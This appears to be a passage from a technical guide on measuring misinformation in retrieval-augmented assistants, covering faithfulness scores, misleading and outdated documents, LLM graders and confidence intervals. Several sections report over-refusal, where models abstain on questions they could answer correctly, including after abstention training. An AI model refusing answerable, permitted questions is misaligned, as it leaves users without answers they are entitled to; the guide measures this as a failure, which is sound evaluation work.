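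These results seem to conflict with the finding by Joren and colleagues that models abstained less when they had retrieved text. Part of the reason is probably that many of the passages in that study contained the answer, so some abstentions became correct answers. Zhou and colleagues and the Singapore test used only irrelevant passages, and in both the model abstained more. The models and prompts also differed. A developer therefore cannot assume that irrelevant passages will always make a system abstain more or always make it abstain less.

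Training can make over-refusal worse. Zhou and colleagues used prompts without passages to train Qwen to answer "I don't know" to questions it had got wrong. This raised its over-refusal rate with ten irrelevant passages from 35.5 to 67.8 per cent. A version trained with irrelevant passages in its prompts ignored them more often and had an over-refusal rate of 27 per cent. Its share of appropriate responses, meaning correct answers and justified abstentions, rose from 29 to 62 per cent. But with one relevant passage, that share fell from 86.3 to 78.7 per cent because the model abstained on some questions that the passage answered.

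Whether a company should want fewer of these abstentions depends on whether its assistant may use parametric memory, which is what the model learned in training. If the assistant may answer only from the handbook, it is correct to abstain when the search returns ten irrelevant passages, even if the model could answer correctly from memory. If the assistant may also use that memory, abstaining when it could have answered correctly is an over-refusal. Evaluators have to choose one of these rules before they can label a test question, and the prompt should state the rule they chose.

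## Can an answer be faithful to the documents and still be wrong?

An assistant that repeats the 60-day figure from an outdated handbook is faithful to its documents but wrong. Many evaluators still report faithfulness instead of a misinformation rate, because they can measure faithfulness without knowing the true answer.

### How evaluators score faithfulness

Evaluators split the answer into claims, as they do when they check correctness, but compare each claim with the retrieved passages instead of the reference answer. The score is the share of claims that the passages support:

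faithfulness = supported claims / all claims in the answer

Suppose the assistant replies that parental leave lasts 60 days, is fully paid, requires eight weeks' notice and can be split into two blocks. If the old handbook states the first three claims but doesn't mention blocks, faithfulness is 75 per cent. If leave is now 80 days and the other three claims are true, accuracy is also 75 per cent. The scores match, but the faithfulness check counts the true claim about blocks as an error and passes the false claim about 60 days.

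*RAGCHECKER* (Ru, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) presents software that compares each claim with both the reference answer and the passages. It labels claims incorrect if they do not follow from the reference answer, then sorts them by where they appear. A passage counts as relevant if it contains at least one claim from the reference answer.

| Where the incorrect claim appears | RAGChecker's name for the measure | Example |
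|---|---|---|
| In a relevant passage | Relevant noise sensitivity | A passage gives the right number of days but an expired notice period, and the reply repeats both. |
| In an irrelevant passage | Irrelevant noise sensitivity | The reply repeats a rule about doctors' notes from a passage on sick leave. |
| In no passage | Hallucination | The reply gives a figure common among other employers. |

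Only claims that appear in none of the retrieved passages lower the faithfulness score, and these include correct claims from the model's parametric memory. An answer could therefore repeat any number of false statements from the passages and still score 100 per cent.

The researchers tested eight systems, combining two search methods with four models, on 4,162 questions from ten fields. These are the results with the better search method, as percentages of all claims:

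| Model | Faithfulness | Correct claims | Incorrect, in a relevant passage | Incorrect, in an irrelevant passage | Incorrect, in no passage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 92.9 | 62.0 | 28.9 | 3.5 | 5.7 |
| Llama 3 70B | 95.9 | 60.6 | 31.7 | 4.3 | 3.3 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 95.2 | 53.1 | 36.5 | 5.1 | 4.0 |
| Llama 3 8B | 92.7 | 53.8 | 33.5 | 5.5 | 6.6 |

Mixtral was more faithful than GPT-4, but a much smaller share of its claims was correct. Most of the incorrect claims came from relevant passages. Ru and colleagues suggest that models tend to rely on the whole of such a passage, including the parts that don't help answer the question.

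These figures count a true claim as incorrect if it goes beyond the reference answer, so they are not misinformation rates. The share of false claims was probably well below the 38 to 47 per cent that the table implies. Extra detail alone does not explain GPT-4's lead, because its answers contained more claims than Mixtral's (12 against 10 on average).

Ru and colleagues also tried a prompt that asked models to be more faithful, use more of the relevant information and ignore noise. Faithfulness rose from 92.2 to 93.6 per cent, but the share of incorrect claims taken from passages also rose, from 35.4 to 38.1 per cent, which a developer who tracked only faithfulness would have missed.

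### Vectara's hallucination leaderboard

Vectara, a company that sells RAG software and a hallucination detector, publishes a well-known ranking of models by "hallucination rate", which measures faithfulness in summaries. Each model receives articles and an instruction to summarise each one using only the information in the text. The detector then scores each summary from 0 to 1, and the hallucination rate is the share of summaries that score below 0.5.

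Vectara later replaced its original 1,000 articles with a harder set of more than 7,700, some as long as 32,000 tokens. In the first results on this set, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite had the lowest rate, at 3.3 per cent. Gemini 3 Pro, which was new at the time and much more capable, had a rate of 13.6 per cent, and GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 were both above 10 per cent.

The detector compares the summary with the article but does not check whether the article is true, so its results don't show that Flash-Lite would give users the fewest false answers. If the article were the old handbook, a summary that gave the leave as 60 days would pass, and one that gave the current figure of 80 days would fail.

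True additions can therefore raise the rate. In *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards*, Tamber, Bao and colleagues (2025), most of whom worked at Vectara, examine the ranking and the detectors behind it. They draw on FaithBench, for which people labelled 750 summaries, marking information as "benign" if it was true but missing from the article. In 84 of the summaries (11 per cent), benign information was the most serious problem that a majority of the annotators found. The share may differ in ordinary summaries, because FaithBench uses articles on which automatic detectors often disagreed.

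The task also leaves out much of what a RAG system does. It has no search step, and the model does not have to judge whether a passage answers a question or which of two passages to believe. The rate excludes articles that a model declines to summarise, so it is closer to an error rate when answering than to a misinformation rate. Vectara publishes the share of articles each model summarised, so readers can convert the rate to a share of all articles.

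The detector makes mistakes. Tamber and colleagues tested existing detectors on four sets of human-labelled summaries. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of bad summaries a detector catches and the share of good ones it passes, so random guessing scores 50 per cent. Every detector averaged below 78 per cent. The open version of Vectara's detector averaged 65.8 per cent when it judged whole summaries. The current ranking uses a commercial version, which may be better, but small differences between models still deserve little weight.

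The leaderboard helps someone choose a model to summarise documents they already trust, but a company with an old handbook on its server needs to know how a model answers when the documents are wrong.

### When a document is false

Researchers usually study this by altering a passage and checking whether the answer changes. *RAG-Stress*, published in October 2026, took passages that supported the right answer and changed one statement in each so that the passage supported a specific wrong answer. The misleading rate is how often a model then gives that wrong answer to questions it had answered correctly without documents, so it leaves out errors the model would have made anyway.

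The researchers tested seven commercial models, four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, and four search agents, which are models that developers trained by trial and error to use a search engine. Each received two versions of the instructions. The strict version made the documents the main source of truth even if they seemed mistaken, and the lenient version allowed the model's own knowledge to override them. These are results for four of the systems on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, averaged over three positions of the altered statement:

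| System | Accuracy with unaltered passages: strict | Lenient | Misleading rate: strict | Lenient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 92.9% | 93.5% | 15.9% | 5.9% |
| GPT-5.6 | 91.0% | 93.6% | 20.3% | 8.3% |
| Llama 3 8B | 78.0% | 76.8% | 38.3% | 26.0% |
| Search-R1 (search agent) | 83.0% | 84.2% | 49.6% | 41.3% |

With the strict instruction, GPT-5.6 replaced a correct answer with the false one about a fifth of the time. The lenient instruction more than halved that rate without reducing accuracy when the passages were true. Across all fifteen systems, the strict instruction raised the misleading rate by 11 to 13.5 percentage points on average, depending on the set of questions. The effect was similar on medical exam questions in English and Chinese.

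The strict instruction might still be worthwhile if it helped models use true documents to correct their mistakes. The researchers tested this separately on 500 questions with two small models. The instruction made the models replace right answers with false ones more often, by 14 and 9.7 points, but did not clearly increase the number of wrong answers they corrected.

The altered passages were reasonably convincing. Reviewers checked 1,000 of them and found that 88 per cent met every quality standard, such as supporting the false answer and reading fluently. The comparison between models is less reliable, because each model's rate covers only the questions it could answer without the passages, and those questions differed between models. This restriction also limits how far the rates apply to private documents. A model can use stored information about who starred in a film to detect that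 a passage names the wrong person, but it has no such information about one company's leave policy. The lenient instruction, which allows a model to use its own information, therefore does not help with questions like that.

### Why telling a model to abstain does not solve the problem

In *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context*, Setiawan (2026) tested whether instructing a model to abstain when unsure helps here. The test used three small models, Phi-4-mini, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, which have 3.8 to 8 billion parameters. The benchmark, GRAB-RAG, asks the same questions with good passages, partly irrelevant ones, no useful passage, or one misleading passage among four that do not contain the answer. Its 1,000 questions come from HotpotQA and Natural Questions, which is based on real searches. Setiawan could create a suitable misleading passage for 532 of them.

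One instruction told the models to abstain if the passages did not contain enough information. When no passage had the answer, the models answered at most 1 per cent of the questions, but when there was a misleading passage, they answered 41.6 per cent. Of those answers, 63 per cent repeated the false answer in the passage and only 3 per cent were correct. Setiawan counts every answer in this condition as a failure, even a correct one. Without the correct answers, the misinformation rate was still about 40 per cent.

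In a sense, the models followed the instruction. The misleading passage was "sufficient" as Joren and colleagues use the word, even though it was false.

Setiawan compared several other methods. The figures are averages across the models and both sets of questions:

| Method | Questions answered with a misleading passage | Questions answered with good passages |
|---|---|---|
| No advice about abstaining | 58.2% | 91.7% |
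| Abstain if information is insufficient | 41.6% | 79.3% |
| Reason about this step by step first | 37.8% | 78.5% |
| Also answer without documents, and abstain if the two answers differ | 13.3% | 33.4% |
| Also answer without documents, and abstain if a passage contradicts that answer | 14.0% | 54.7% |

Step-by-step reasoning made little difference, because the models still assessed whether they had enough information. The last two methods check for conflicts with the model's memory. They prevented most of the false answers but also led the models to abstain on many questions for which the passages were correct. Both methods use memory only when the model is fairly confident in it, and small models' memories are unreliable. Without documents, the three models answered just 12 per cent of the questions correctly.

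Larger models contain more factual knowledge and might do better, but Setiawan did not test any. The tested models were also compressed versions that can run on a home computer. In an audit of 200 altered passages, 13 per cent had an obvious fault, such as a replacement of the wrong type, which probably made the changes easier to spot. Without these faults, the models might have repeated even more false answers.

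### Outdated documents

An outdated handbook is harder to detect than an invented fact, because it was true when the company wrote it and may contain nothing that sounds implausible. Few studies test this directly. Chen, Qian and colleagues (2026) come closest in *Does RAG Know When Retrieval Is Wrong?* They had a language model alter passages in four ways, including one they call "temporal shift", and tested Gemini 2.5 Flash on 2,250 of the altered passages.

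With an ordinary RAG prompt, the model answered 58.4 per cent of questions correctly when the passage named the wrong person or thing, and 68.8 per cent when the alteration was a temporal shift. When the model was told to use the passages but override them if they conflicted with established facts, accuracy rose to 79.3 per cent for wrong names but only to 70 per cent for temporal shifts, a gain within the margin of error. With a longer prompt, the model had to state the passage's answer and its own, find the statement that caused any conflict, and then decide. Accuracy rose to 88 per cent for wrong names, but there was again no clear benefit for temporal shifts.

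These artificial changes may not resemble the documents that companies forget to delete. Still, the results suggest that prompting a model to check passages against what it learned in training works better for wrong names than for wrong times. A company can avoid relying on this check by removing old editions, or by storing a date with each passage so that the model can identify the current one.

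Chen and colleagues also ran a deliberately extreme test with passages that stated common misconceptions, such as the belief that cracking your knuckles causes arthritis. With the ordinary prompt, accuracy was 15 per cent. An answer that agrees with the knuckle passage is faithful to it but wrong. If the model disagrees with the passage, its answer alone does not show whether it detected the conflict or did not use the passage at all.

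### Documents that people actually wrote

In all the passages described so far, researchers or their software introduced the errors. *Worse than Zero-shot?* (Zeng, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) instead used Reddit discussions. Its benchmark, RAGuard, contains 2,648 statements by US presidential candidates that the fact-checking organisation PolitiFact had rated, and models had to decide whether each was true or false. The researchers labelled 16 per cent of the benchmark's 16,331 Reddit documents as supporting, 11 per cent as misleading and the rest as unrelated.

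They tested eight models, including these five:

| Model | Accuracy without documents | With five retrieved documents | With misleading documents only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 74.5% | 68.6% | 36.0% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 70.0% | 57.8% | 38.3% |
| GPT-4o | 67.3% | 65.9% | 46.0% |
| Mistral 7B | 64.0% | 58.9% | 26.9% |
| o4-mini | 63.7% | 63.1% | 33.4% |

All eight models were less accurate with retrieved documents than without them, even though the prompt warned that the documents might be irrelevant or incorrect. The models could not abstain, so any drop in accuracy meant an equal rise in wrong answers. With only misleading documents, every model was right less than half the time.

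However, the researchers labelled a document "misleading" if GPT-4 judged the statement wrongly when given only that document. The low accuracy in the last column therefore partly results from how they chose the documents. GPT-4o did best in that column, which suggests that the documents are not difficult only for GPT models. But only 788 statements have a misleading document, and these may be harder to judge than the rest.

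Many of the documents also contain no outright falsehood. In one example, a model treated a Reddit user's opinion as evidence against a statement. In another, the model missed that the document and the statement were about different years. These answers were wrong because the model misread the document, so a careful faithfulness check should catch them. RAGuard's results therefore include both answers that faithfully repeat bad sources and answers that misread acceptable ones.

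Four people judged 64 of the statements. The two non-experts did better with the documents than without them, and the two experts did well either way. Four people are too few to establish how humans compare with models, but the results suggest that the documents were possible to interpret. Reddit is also an unusually poor source for checking political claims. An organisation that searches official records should expect fewer misleading documents, though some may still conflict.

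#### Why these tests need a control

In *Evaluating RAG Reliability under Clean, Misleading, and Mixed Retrieval*, Yigit-Sert (2026) gave models three passages and varied how many were false. GPT-4o had answered 74 of the 100 questions correctly without documents. It got 56.8 per cent of those 74 wrong when all three passages were false, and 41.9 per cent wrong when one was false and the other two came from Wikipedia.

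Even with three Wikipedia passages and no false ones, 37.8 per cent of answers were wrong. The false passages therefore account for only about 19 points of the 56.8 per cent. Yigit-Sert did not check the Wikipedia passages by hand, so some may have been incomplete or irrelevant. Replies that failed to state the correct fact also counted as wrong, which could include abstentions. A single false passage added about 4 points, or three of the 74 questions, which could easily be chance.

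### Is the model or the collection responsible?

When an assistant repeats the old handbook's figure, the employee gets a false answer, even if the model can be excused. The model received one relevant document, nothing indicated that the document was wrong, and the instructions may have been to use nothing else. The company had left the document on the server.

It helps to separate the question of how many false answers users receive from the question of who could have prevented them. The company's assistant gave 100 wrong answers to 1,000 questions. Suppose the company traces each one and finds the following:

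| What the model received | Wrong answers | What might have prevented them |
|---|---|---|
| A false or outdated passage and no correct one, and the answer repeats it | 15 | Better documents or a better search |
| A correct passage and a false one, and the answer repeats the false one | 10 | Removing the false passage, or a model that chooses the correct one |
| No passage that supports the answer | 75 | A model that abstains or reads more carefully |

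The misinformation rate is 10 per cent. If the company subtracts the 15 errors made when the model had only bad information, the model's own error rate is 8.5 per cent. If it counts only unfaithful answers, the rate falls to 7.5 per cent, because a faithfulness check passes any answer that a retrieved passage supports, even if another passage contradicts it.

Someone comparing two models on the same documents could reasonably exclude the 15 answers, since neither model had a way to get them right. The 10 answers with conflicting passages are harder to excuse. If the passages were dated, the model could have chosen the current edition. If they weren't, the company's document preparation is mainly at fault, although the model could have pointed out the conflict instead of choosing one passage.

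The benchmarks differ on when an answer based on a misleading passage counts as the model's failure. Setiawan always counts it, which is a demanding standard when the model has no other evidence. The misleading rate in *RAG-Stress* includes only cases where the model had already shown that it could answer correctly. That is fairer to the model, but the rate might include no questions about a private leave policy. Neither choice should affect the misinformation rate that a company reports for its whole system, which has to include all 100 wrong answers.

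Tracing the errors also shows the company where to focus its effort. Deleting the old handbook could prevent up to 25 of the wrong answers without any change to the model. Training the model to be more faithful would not prevent any of those 25, and might add to them if it became less likely to dispute a passage. But a model allowed to override the documents might "correct" the company's 80 days to a figure more common elsewhere if 80 is unusually generous. The tests in *RAG-Stress* used public facts that the models had often already learned, so they do not measure how often this would happen with a company's own rules.

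## How are answers graded, and how certain is the measured rate?

The company's figure of 100 wrong answers in 1,000 is right only if the grading is correct. A grader can mistake a right answer for a wrong one, or an abstention for an answer. Even with perfect grading, a different set of 1,000 questions would give a somewhat different count. When a misinformation rate is only 2 or 3 per cent, these errors can be as large as the rate.

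### The grading procedure

Evaluators start by writing a rubric so that different graders give the same reply the same grade. For CRAG, Yang and colleagues told human graders to mark a reply incorrect if it had a major factual error, such as a wrong date or number. For smaller errors, the graders had to consider whether the error could mislead users about what they had asked. They saw the question, the time it was asked and the reply, and checked the facts with a search engine. The rubric also counts irrelevant and unintelligible replies as incorrect, although these may state nothing false. A company that wants to count only false answers should give them a separate grade.

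Graders next separate abstentions from attempted answers and compare each attempt with the reference answer. Simple text matching is not enough, because when the correct answer is 80 days, it can reject "eighty days" and accept "60 days, not 80". In CRAG's automatic grading, software accepts exact matches and a language model judges the rest.

Graders will disagree about some replies, so evaluators need a rule for settling these cases. In CRAG's human grading, two people judged each answer. They agreed 94 per cent of the time, and a third, more experienced grader decided the rest. When language models do the grading, evaluators can use a majority vote.

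Finally, people should regrade a random sample of replies without seeing the original grades. The sample has to include replies marked correct and replies marked as abstentions, because people who recheck only the answers marked wrong will never find the false answers that the grader missed.

### Abstentions mistaken for wrong answers

Grading software that fails to recognise an abstention usually counts it as a wrong answer, because it does not contain the reference answer. *FATHOMS-RAG* (Hildebrand, Taylor and colleagues, 2025) reports this problem in its own test of 93 questions about eight AI research papers. The software compares each reply with a small set of examples that people have labelled "statement" or "abstention", and gives it the label of the example closest in meaning. A reply labelled "statement" counts as a hallucination if it lacks any part of the reference answer.

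A reviewer who checked 48 replies by hand found that the software had labelled abstentions with wording such as "the provided excerpt does not contain" as statements. This happened in two of the 18 replies from a text-only pipeline (11 per cent), but with so small a sample the true share could be from about 1 to 35 per cent. The pipeline's published hallucination rates were 44 to 75 per cent, depending on the model. The researchers added more examples for future tests, but the published rates still include any abstentions the software missed.

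Do Rosario and colleagues found a similar fault before their August 2026 comparison of three RAG products. They used a small language model to detect abstentions, and in trial runs it failed without any warning. The backup rule would then have scored every abstention as a wrong answer. They fixed the fault before the main test, but their results show what it would have done:

| Product | Misinformation rate | Rate if every abstention counted as wrong |
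|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.9% | 5.2% |
| CustomGPT.ai | 2.3% | 13.4% |
| Gemini | 3.0% | 3.2% |

Gemini's rate would have gone from the highest to the lowest because it almost never abstained. Evaluators can catch a fault like this by adding some obvious abstentions to each batch and checking how the software labels them.

The opposite mistake is to grade a false answer as an abstention, which lowers the measured misinformation rate. For example, "The documents don't give a figure, but it is usually 60 days" begins like an abstention but then gives a false answer. The test set for the grading software should therefore include such replies too.

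### How reliable are language models as graders?

Yang and colleagues used two language models to grade CRAG answers and compared their grades with those of people. Both models recognised every abstention, but they differed on wrong answers:

| Grader model | Wrong answers it caught | "Incorrect" grades that people agreed with | Answers marked incorrect for every 100 that were |
|---|---|---|---|
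| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 97.8% | 86.8% | 113 |
| Llama 3 70B | 97.2% | 98.7% | 98 |

The last column is the first percentage divided by the second. GPT-3.5 Turbo missed very few wrong answers but rejected many acceptable ones, so it overstated the misinformation rate by about an eighth. Llama 3's two kinds of error almost cancelled out. Yang and colleagues reported the average of the two models' results, partly because a model may grade its own replies too leniently. The average reduces that bias but includes half of GPT-3.5 Turbo's overstatement.

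Both graders are now old. Do Rosario and colleagues used a panel of three newer models (GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3 Flash). They gave each model the question, the reference answer and a reply without the product's name, and took the majority verdict. All three models agreed on 98.9 per cent of 11,080 gradings, and each differed from the final verdict in at most 0.6 per cent.

Daily usage limits on one or more models initially left 815 gradings missing one of their three votes. If the other two models disagreed, a designated primary grader decided. The researchers collected the missing votes the next day, which changed 12 grades, the same 12 that the primary grader had decided. Ten of the changes favoured CustomGPT.ai, the researchers' employer. The researchers had set the rule for replacing missing votes in advance and published every vote, so others can check whether the changes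 were legitimate. Only 12 of 11,080 grades changed, but CustomGPT.ai had only about 70 wrong answers in total, so the ten changes in its favour could noticeably affect its rate.

Each of the three graders came from the same model family as one of the products. In trial runs, the GPT grader cast the deciding vote for an OpenAI product in only one of 544 gradings, and leaving that grader out did not change the rankings. The researchers did not report the same check for the Gemini grader.

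High agreement does not prove the grades are right. All three models used the same reference answers, so a mistake in one could lead all three to give the same wrong grade.

### Do experts agree on what is misinformation?

Answers to short factual questions are relatively easy to grade. Bertin, Branchi and colleagues (2025), in *Efficacy of Large Language Models in Providing Evidence-Based Patient Education*, studied longer answers about coeliac disease, an immune reaction to gluten. Six specialists read three chatbots' answers to 20 questions, rated their accuracy on a five-point scale, and separately marked whether each answer contained misinformation. The grading problem is the same for a RAG system, although these chatbots were not set up to answer from a fixed collection of documents.

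The researchers measured agreement with kappa, which is 0 if graders agree only as often as chance would predict and 1 if they always agree. Kappa was 0.05 for ChatGPT-4, 0.10 for Claude 3.7 and 0.19 for Gemini 2.0. For ChatGPT-4, this means two specialists gave the same verdict about 66 per cent of the time, compared with 64 per cent expected by chance.

The published misinformation rates of 13.3 to 24.2 per cent are hard to interpret because they are shares of the specialists' ratings, not of the answers. ChatGPT-4's rate of 23.3 per cent comes from 28 "yes" votes on 20 answers. Those votes could have fallen mostly on a few bad answers, or every answer could have received at least one. The share of answers counted as containing misinformation would depend on whether one vote or a majority was enough.

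Part of the disagreement may come from the definition of misinformation, which included presenting a "controversial" claim as fact. One of the answers that drew the most votes understated the long-term risks of not following a strict gluten-free diet, and specialists can reasonably differ on how strongly an answer should emphasise a risk. They would probably agree more if they split the answer into claims and checked each one against a named guideline.

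Experts can also agree and be wrong. In *Expert-rated accuracy and safety of patient-facing dental radiology responses* (Kapoor, Garg and colleagues, 2026), three radiologists scored misinformation in 60 chatbot answers from 0 to 4. Their agreement was high, at 0.88 on a scale where 1 is perfect, though this partly reflects large differences between the chatbots. All three gave every ChatGPT answer a misinformation score of 0. The researchers later checked the answers against current guidelines and found outdated advice about lead aprons or thyroid collars in one of ChatGPT's 20 answers, 12 of Gemini's and 11 of Copilot's. One Copilot answer said such shields are "always used", and all three radiologists had rated its accuracy 4 out of 5.

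### Correcting for grading errors

Small grading errors matter most when wrong answers are rare. Suppose 2 per cent of an assistant's replies are wrong, and a grader model flags 95 per cent of these but also 1 per cent of the other replies. In 1,000 replies, it flags 19 of the 20 wrong ones and about 10 of the other 980. The reported rate is therefore 2.9 per cent, about 1.4 times the true rate, even though the model grades about 99 per cent of replies correctly.

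Let *r* be the true misinformation rate, *m* the measured rate, *s* the share of wrong answers the grader catches and *f* the share of other replies it wrongly flags. Then:

*m* = *sr* + *f*(1 − *r*)

Solving for *r* gives the correction:

*r* = (*m* − *f*) / (*s* − *f*)

In the example, (0.0288 − 0.01) / (0.95 − 0.01) = 0.02, which is the true rate. Epidemiologists have used this formula since the 1970s to correct for imperfect medical tests. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to grader models. Without the correction, the measured rate in the example would be too high if the true rate were below about 17 per cent and too low if it were above that.

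#### Estimating the grader's errors

To use the formula, evaluators must estimate *s* and *f* from replies that people have graded. Suppose they find that the grader flagged two of 200 replies that are not wrong. Their estimate of *f* is 1 per cent, but its 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 0.1 to 3.6 per cent. The corrected misinformation rate would be 2.9 per cent at the lower end of that interval and below zero at the upper end.

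Lee and colleagues therefore calculate a margin of error that includes the uncertainty in *s* and *f*. With 1,000 test questions, and 200 replies that are not wrong and 50 wrong ones for checking the grader, their basic formula gives a margin of about 1.8 percentage points either way. If *s* and *f* were known exactly, the margin would be 1.1 points. Almost all the difference comes from the uncertainty in *f*, so when the misinformation rate is low, people should spend most of their checking time on replies that are not wrong. Lee and colleagues suggest using a small pilot to decide how many replies of each kind to check.

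A simpler option is to have a person review every reply the grader flags. In the example, that person would read 29 replies and clear 10, leaving a count of 19 wrong answers, compared with the true number of 20. *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026) describes a system that automates some of this review. When the grader model's confidence falls below a threshold, it searches the web for evidence, and if its confidence is still too low, it passes the reply to a person. The researchers use replies with known grades to set the threshold so that the error rate among the model's own verdicts is very likely to stay below a chosen limit.

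Some organisations only need to know whether a rate is below a limit. For this purpose, *Noisy but Valid* (2026) adjusts the limit instead of the measured rate. With the grader in the example, a true rate of 3 per cent would produce a measured rate of about 3.8 per cent, so a limit of 3 per cent becomes about 3.8 per cent. The measured rate must be far enough below the adjusted limit that chance is an unlikely explanation.

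#### When the grader treats systems differently

A correction for grader error that works for one assistant may not work for another. Suppose two assistants each give misinformation in 2 per cent of their replies, but the grader also wrongly flags 1 per cent of the first assistant's remaining replies and 2 per cent of the second's, perhaps because the second writes longer replies. If the company applies the first assistant's correction to both, the second's misinformation rate appears to be 3 per cent.

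Using the same correction for different systems can reverse a comparison, as Fiedler (2026) shows in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*. He graded answers by two small models, Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5, to questions from the MMLU-Pro exam. On biology questions, the graders distinguished right answers from wrong ones much better for Qwen than for Gemma. In one comparison, using a shared correction led to high confidence that the wrong model was more accurate. Evaluators should therefore estimate *s* and *f* separately for each system until they have evidence that these hardly differ between systems.

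The choice of grader and the wording of its instructions add further uncertainty. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, found that the usual standard errors were 53 to 70 per cent too small in two applications, on safety and political ideology, because they ignored these choices. Adding test questions narrows the reported margin of error but does not reduce the grader's bias.

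### How many questions are enough?

Suppose the company asks 300 questions and finds no wrong answers. The true misinformation rate could be about 1 per cent, because an assistant with that rate has a 5 per cent chance of answering 300 questions without an error (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). If there are no errors in *n* questions, the upper 95 per cent limit on the rate is about 3/*n*. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide to assessing the harms of medical treatments, gives the same rule and advises readers to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked for harm. If the company's grader catches only half the wrong answers, the limit rises to about 2 per cent.

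When at least one answer is wrong, *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends reporting the standard error, which is the square root of *r*(1 − *r*)/*n*, where *r* is the measured rate and *n* is the number of questions. The 95 per cent confidence interval is roughly the measured rate plus or minus twice the standard error. If 20 of 1,000 answers are wrong, the interval runs from about 1.1 to 2.9 per cent.

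Comparing two systems takes many more questions. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing language models, includes a standard formula for the number needed. For two systems with true rates *r*₁ and *r*₂, each needs about:

*n* = 7.85 × [*r*₁(1 − *r*₁) + *r*₂(1 − *r*₂)] / (*r*₁ − *r*₂)²

The 7.85 corresponds to a test with an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real difference (its power) and a 5 per cent chance of reporting a difference when none exists.

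| True misinformation rates | Questions per system |
|---|---|
| 2% and 3% | 3,800 |
| 2% and 4% | 1,100 |
| 2% and 6% | 370 |

A rate of 3 per cent means 50 per cent more false answers than a rate of 2 per cent. Users would care about that difference, but a test of 1,000 questions would usually fail to detect it.

The formula assumes that each system answers its own random set of questions. If both answer the same questions, fewer may be enough, because neither system can get an easier set. Suppose both systems are wrong on 1.5 per cent of the questions, only the first is wrong on another 0.5 per cent, and only the second on another 1.5 per cent. Their rates are still 2 and 3 per cent, but the evaluators now need only about 1,600 questions, because questions that both systems get wrong don't affect the comparison. The number needed does not fall if the systems' errors overlap no more than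 chance would predict. Miller recommends this paired analysis whenever two models answer the same questions, because it requires nothing extra.

Comparing many systems also raises the chance of a false alarm. Four systems make six pairs, and if each comparison had an independent 5 per cent chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one would be about one in four. To reduce this risk, Do Rosario and colleagues used a stricter threshold of 0.83 per cent per pair. *evalci* makes a similar adjustment and applies it to every pair, so that users cannot report only the favourable comparisons.

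#### Questions that succeed or fail together

Suppose the company writes 300 test questions from ten documents, including 30 from the old handbook. The assistant may get many of those 30 wrong for the same reason, so they provide less information than 30 unrelated questions. Miller gives a real example from DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages. When he accounted for questions that shared a passage, the standard error tripled.

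*How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (2026) notes that the usual adjustment for this tends to understate the uncertainty when a test set draws on only two to ten sources, as test sets often do. The paper instead uses earlier evaluations to estimate how much results vary between sources. For the company, writing three questions about each of 100 documents would usually give a more precise rate than writing 30 about each of ten.

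#### Repeated runs

A language model may answer the same question differently each time. In the August 2026 comparison, about 1 to 3 per cent of outcomes changed between runs, which is about as large as the products' misinformation rates. But the changes mostly cancelled out, and the rankings were the same in every run. A single run can therefore estimate the overall rate reasonably well, but it doesn't reliably show which questions a product gets wrong.

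Repeating questions reduces only the uncertainty that comes from this randomness, so it doesn't help when the assistant gives the old handbook's figure every time. In Miller's example, the questions range evenly from those a model always gets wrong to those it always gets right. Asking each question twice cuts the variance (the square of the standard error) by a third, and asking four times cuts it by half. No number of repeats can cut it by more than two-thirds.

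Evaluators should average the scores from repeated runs of each question before calculating the standard error, because repeats do not count as extra questions. Miller also advises against reducing a model's randomness just to get steadier results, since this can change its answers, and evaluators would no longer be testing the system people use.

### Wrong and outdated reference answers

Even a perfect grader gives wrong grades if the reference answers are wrong. When Yang and colleagues audited CRAG, they corrected 5 per cent of the reference answers. They then rechecked questions on which simple systems' answers had differed from the reference, and changed another 2 per cent. If 2 per cent of a test's reference answers are wrong and a system answers those questions correctly, its measured misinformation rate will be 2 percentage points too high. Rechecking disagreements finds wrong reference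 answers efficiently, but it misses those where the systems gave the same wrong answer.

Reference answers also become outdated. *When Benchmarks Age* (Jiang, Chang and colleagues, 2025) examined five popular tests published between 2017 and 2023. One of them still gave China as the world's most populous country, although India has overtaken it. Among questions whose answers can change, 24 to 64 per cent of the reference answers were out of date by July 2025. On 17 to 24 per cent of these questions, GPT-4o mini gave a current answer that the test would mark wrong. The figures are approximate because software looked up the current answers and was right on about 90 per cent of those that people checked.

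This is a particular problem for RAG because a system with up-to-date documents is more likely to disagree with an outdated reference answer. If the company replaced the old handbook but left "60 days" in its test, the assistant would start giving the right answer and its measured misinformation rate would rise.

One way to handle reference answers that go out of date is to attach a date to each one. *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers* (2026) presents a test that does this for individual claims, such as who runs a company. An employer could do the same by recording when each leave policy took effect and rechecking the affected questions whenever a policy changes.

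### The mix of questions

A carefully measured rate can still be wrong for users if they ask different questions from those in the test. Yang and colleagues addressed this by recalculating the results of five commercial products in 2024. They gave more weight to the types of question that people ask most often, such as requests for simple facts, and less to rarer types:

| Product | Wrong answers, all questions equal | Wrong answers, weighted by real use |
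|---|---|---|
| Copilot Pro | 17.9% | 14.3% |
| Gemini Advanced | 16.6% | 12.7% |
| ChatGPT Plus | 25.0% | 25.7% |
| Meta's smart-glasses assistant | 16.0% | 14.1% |
| Perplexity.ai | 25.3% | 20.9% |

Although the products' answers had not changed, four of the five rates fell and ChatGPT Plus's rose slightly. Gemini Advanced replaced Meta's assistant as the product with the lowest rate, and ChatGPT Plus replaced Perplexity.ai as the one with the highest.

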